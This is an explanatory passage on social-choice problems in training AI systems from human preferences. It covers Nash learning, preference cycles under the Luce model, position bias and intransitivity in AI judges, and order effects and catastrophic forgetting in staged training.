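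*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several weaknesses of Nash learning, some of which other majority methods share. If people split 50.1 to 49.9 per cent between two responses, Nash learning always gives the more popular one, as does reward learning without a penalty, so a large minority may never get the response it prefers. If two people in a thousand then switch to the other response, Nash learning always gives that one instead.

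A response can also become less likely when it gains support. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A, so each response has a probability of one third. If a tenth of the people, who had ranked B just above A, then swap the two, A's majority over B grows to 70 per cent. C's probability depends on the margin between A and B, so it rises to one half, while A's falls to one quarter.

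Drawing one person at random and giving that person's favourite response would avoid both problems. But pairwise comparisons don't show how many people rank each response first, because populations with different favourites can produce the same splits on every pair. Kim and colleagues propose a method that works out which distributions of favourites fit the comparisons, then sets the probability of giving each response close to those distributions. Each response's probability is at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first, but the method doesn't always choose a Condorcet winner.

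In practice, developers can only approximate these results. They train a language model against versions of itself, over an open-ended range of responses, and keep a penalty for moving away from the original model. The distortion guarantee still holds with this penalty if the model is compared with others that move no further from the original.

### How likely cycles are in preference data

All this matters more if cycles are common. *Statistical Impossibility* gives some reasons to expect them, but each depends heavily on an assumption. One is a simulation with three responses, which can be ranked in six ways. About 6 per cent of populations have a cycle if every way of dividing the population among the six rankings is equally likely, but nothing suggests that real opinions come from such a draw.

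The main theorem covers the more general *Luce model*, which allows some responses to be much more popular than others. Each response has a weight, and a person forms a ranking by drawing a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. As with equally likely rankings, adding responses makes a cycle almost certain and a Condorcet winner very unlikely, provided the weights stay within fixed limits and there are at least three people. The chance of no cycle shrinks exponentially. With three people, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

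These cycles occur within a small panel. Under the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Population majorities therefore rank the responses by weight, and can't form a cycle unless weights are equal. In the theorem, the number of people stays fixed while the number of responses grows, so a few unusual rankings eventually reverse some majorities. A developer with five labellers and a hundred responses therefore has good reason to expect a cycle in the data, but the theorem doesn't show that the public's preferences contain one.

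Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), however, ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates almost every basic condition of social choice theory. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of the paper, RLHF does agree with majorities and choose a Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

This is consistent with the Borda result, which assumes data on how opinion splits on each pair. A single label doesn't record that split. The split is also lost when developers collect several labels for each pair but keep only the majority's choice, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do. With an even pool, the fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so a Condorcet winner comes first because it wins all of its contests.

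Neither version helps when there is no Condorcet winner. If we keep only majority choices in the three-way cycle and A makes up half the pool, the scores become 0.500 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.625 for C, so C wins by more than before. Collecting only one label per pair may also hide the cycle. If we pick a person at random to label each of the three pairs, the labels form a cycle only a third of the time. Otherwise they form a ranking, and chance determines which response comes top. A developer who sees no cycle in such data therefore has only weak evidence that people's preferences don't contain one.

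### Order effects in judging and training

Developers increasingly use AI systems to compare responses or to rank other AI systems. An AI judge can show two effects of order that are easy to confuse. In one, its verdict on a single pair depends on which response it reads first, much as some voters favour the candidate at the top of the ballot. Zheng and colleagues documented this in 2023 in the language models of that time. The fault lies within one comparison, and developers can detect it by swapping the responses and asking again.

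The other effect comes from cycles in the judge's verdicts. In 2025, Xu and colleagues studied a benchmark that ranks language models by comparing each one with the same baseline model. They found that the AI judges had intransitive preferences and that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. The rankings were closer to those from human votes when they compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results.

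This result measures the effect of which pairs the judge sees, which also changed the scores in the sampling example. It doesn't show how often a different order of rounds would change the winner of a knockout. To find out, an organiser can record the judge's verdict on every pair, with the responses in both positions, and then recompute the knockout for other orders.

When an AI system filters responses in stages, the order of the stages can change the result even without a preference cycle. Suppose four responses rank W, X, Y, Z from most to least helpful, and the reverse for harmlessness. Keeping the two most helpful responses and then choosing the more harmless one gives X, while keeping the two most harmless and then choosing the more helpful one gives Y.

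When a model is trained on one objective after another, the result can depend on the order for a reason unrelated to voting. Each stage changes the same internal parameters, so later training can erase part of what the model learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. This can happen even when the objectives don't conflict and one person with consistent preferences chose them both. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on ordinary, harmless examples weakened the effects of safety training in models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They didn't test the stages in reverse, so their study doesn't show how much the order changes the result.

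To tell forgetting from a conflict between objectives, a developer can train one model in each order and a third on all the data mixed together. If the first two models differ but the third does well on both objectives, forgetting is the likelier explanation. If the third model can improve on one objective only by getting worse on the other, the objectives conflict, and someone has to decide how much each should count.

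Training in rounds can also recreate an agenda, because each round can change which responses people compare. Many developers collect new comparisons from their latest model. In the sampling example, the first round produces a model that gives C about 93 per cent of the time. If its responses form the next pool, B gets the highest score because it beats C. If the model then gives mostly B, A would come out ahead in the following round, provided it still appeared often enough for people to compare it. Although people's preferences stay the same, the response the final model favours depends on when the developers stop.
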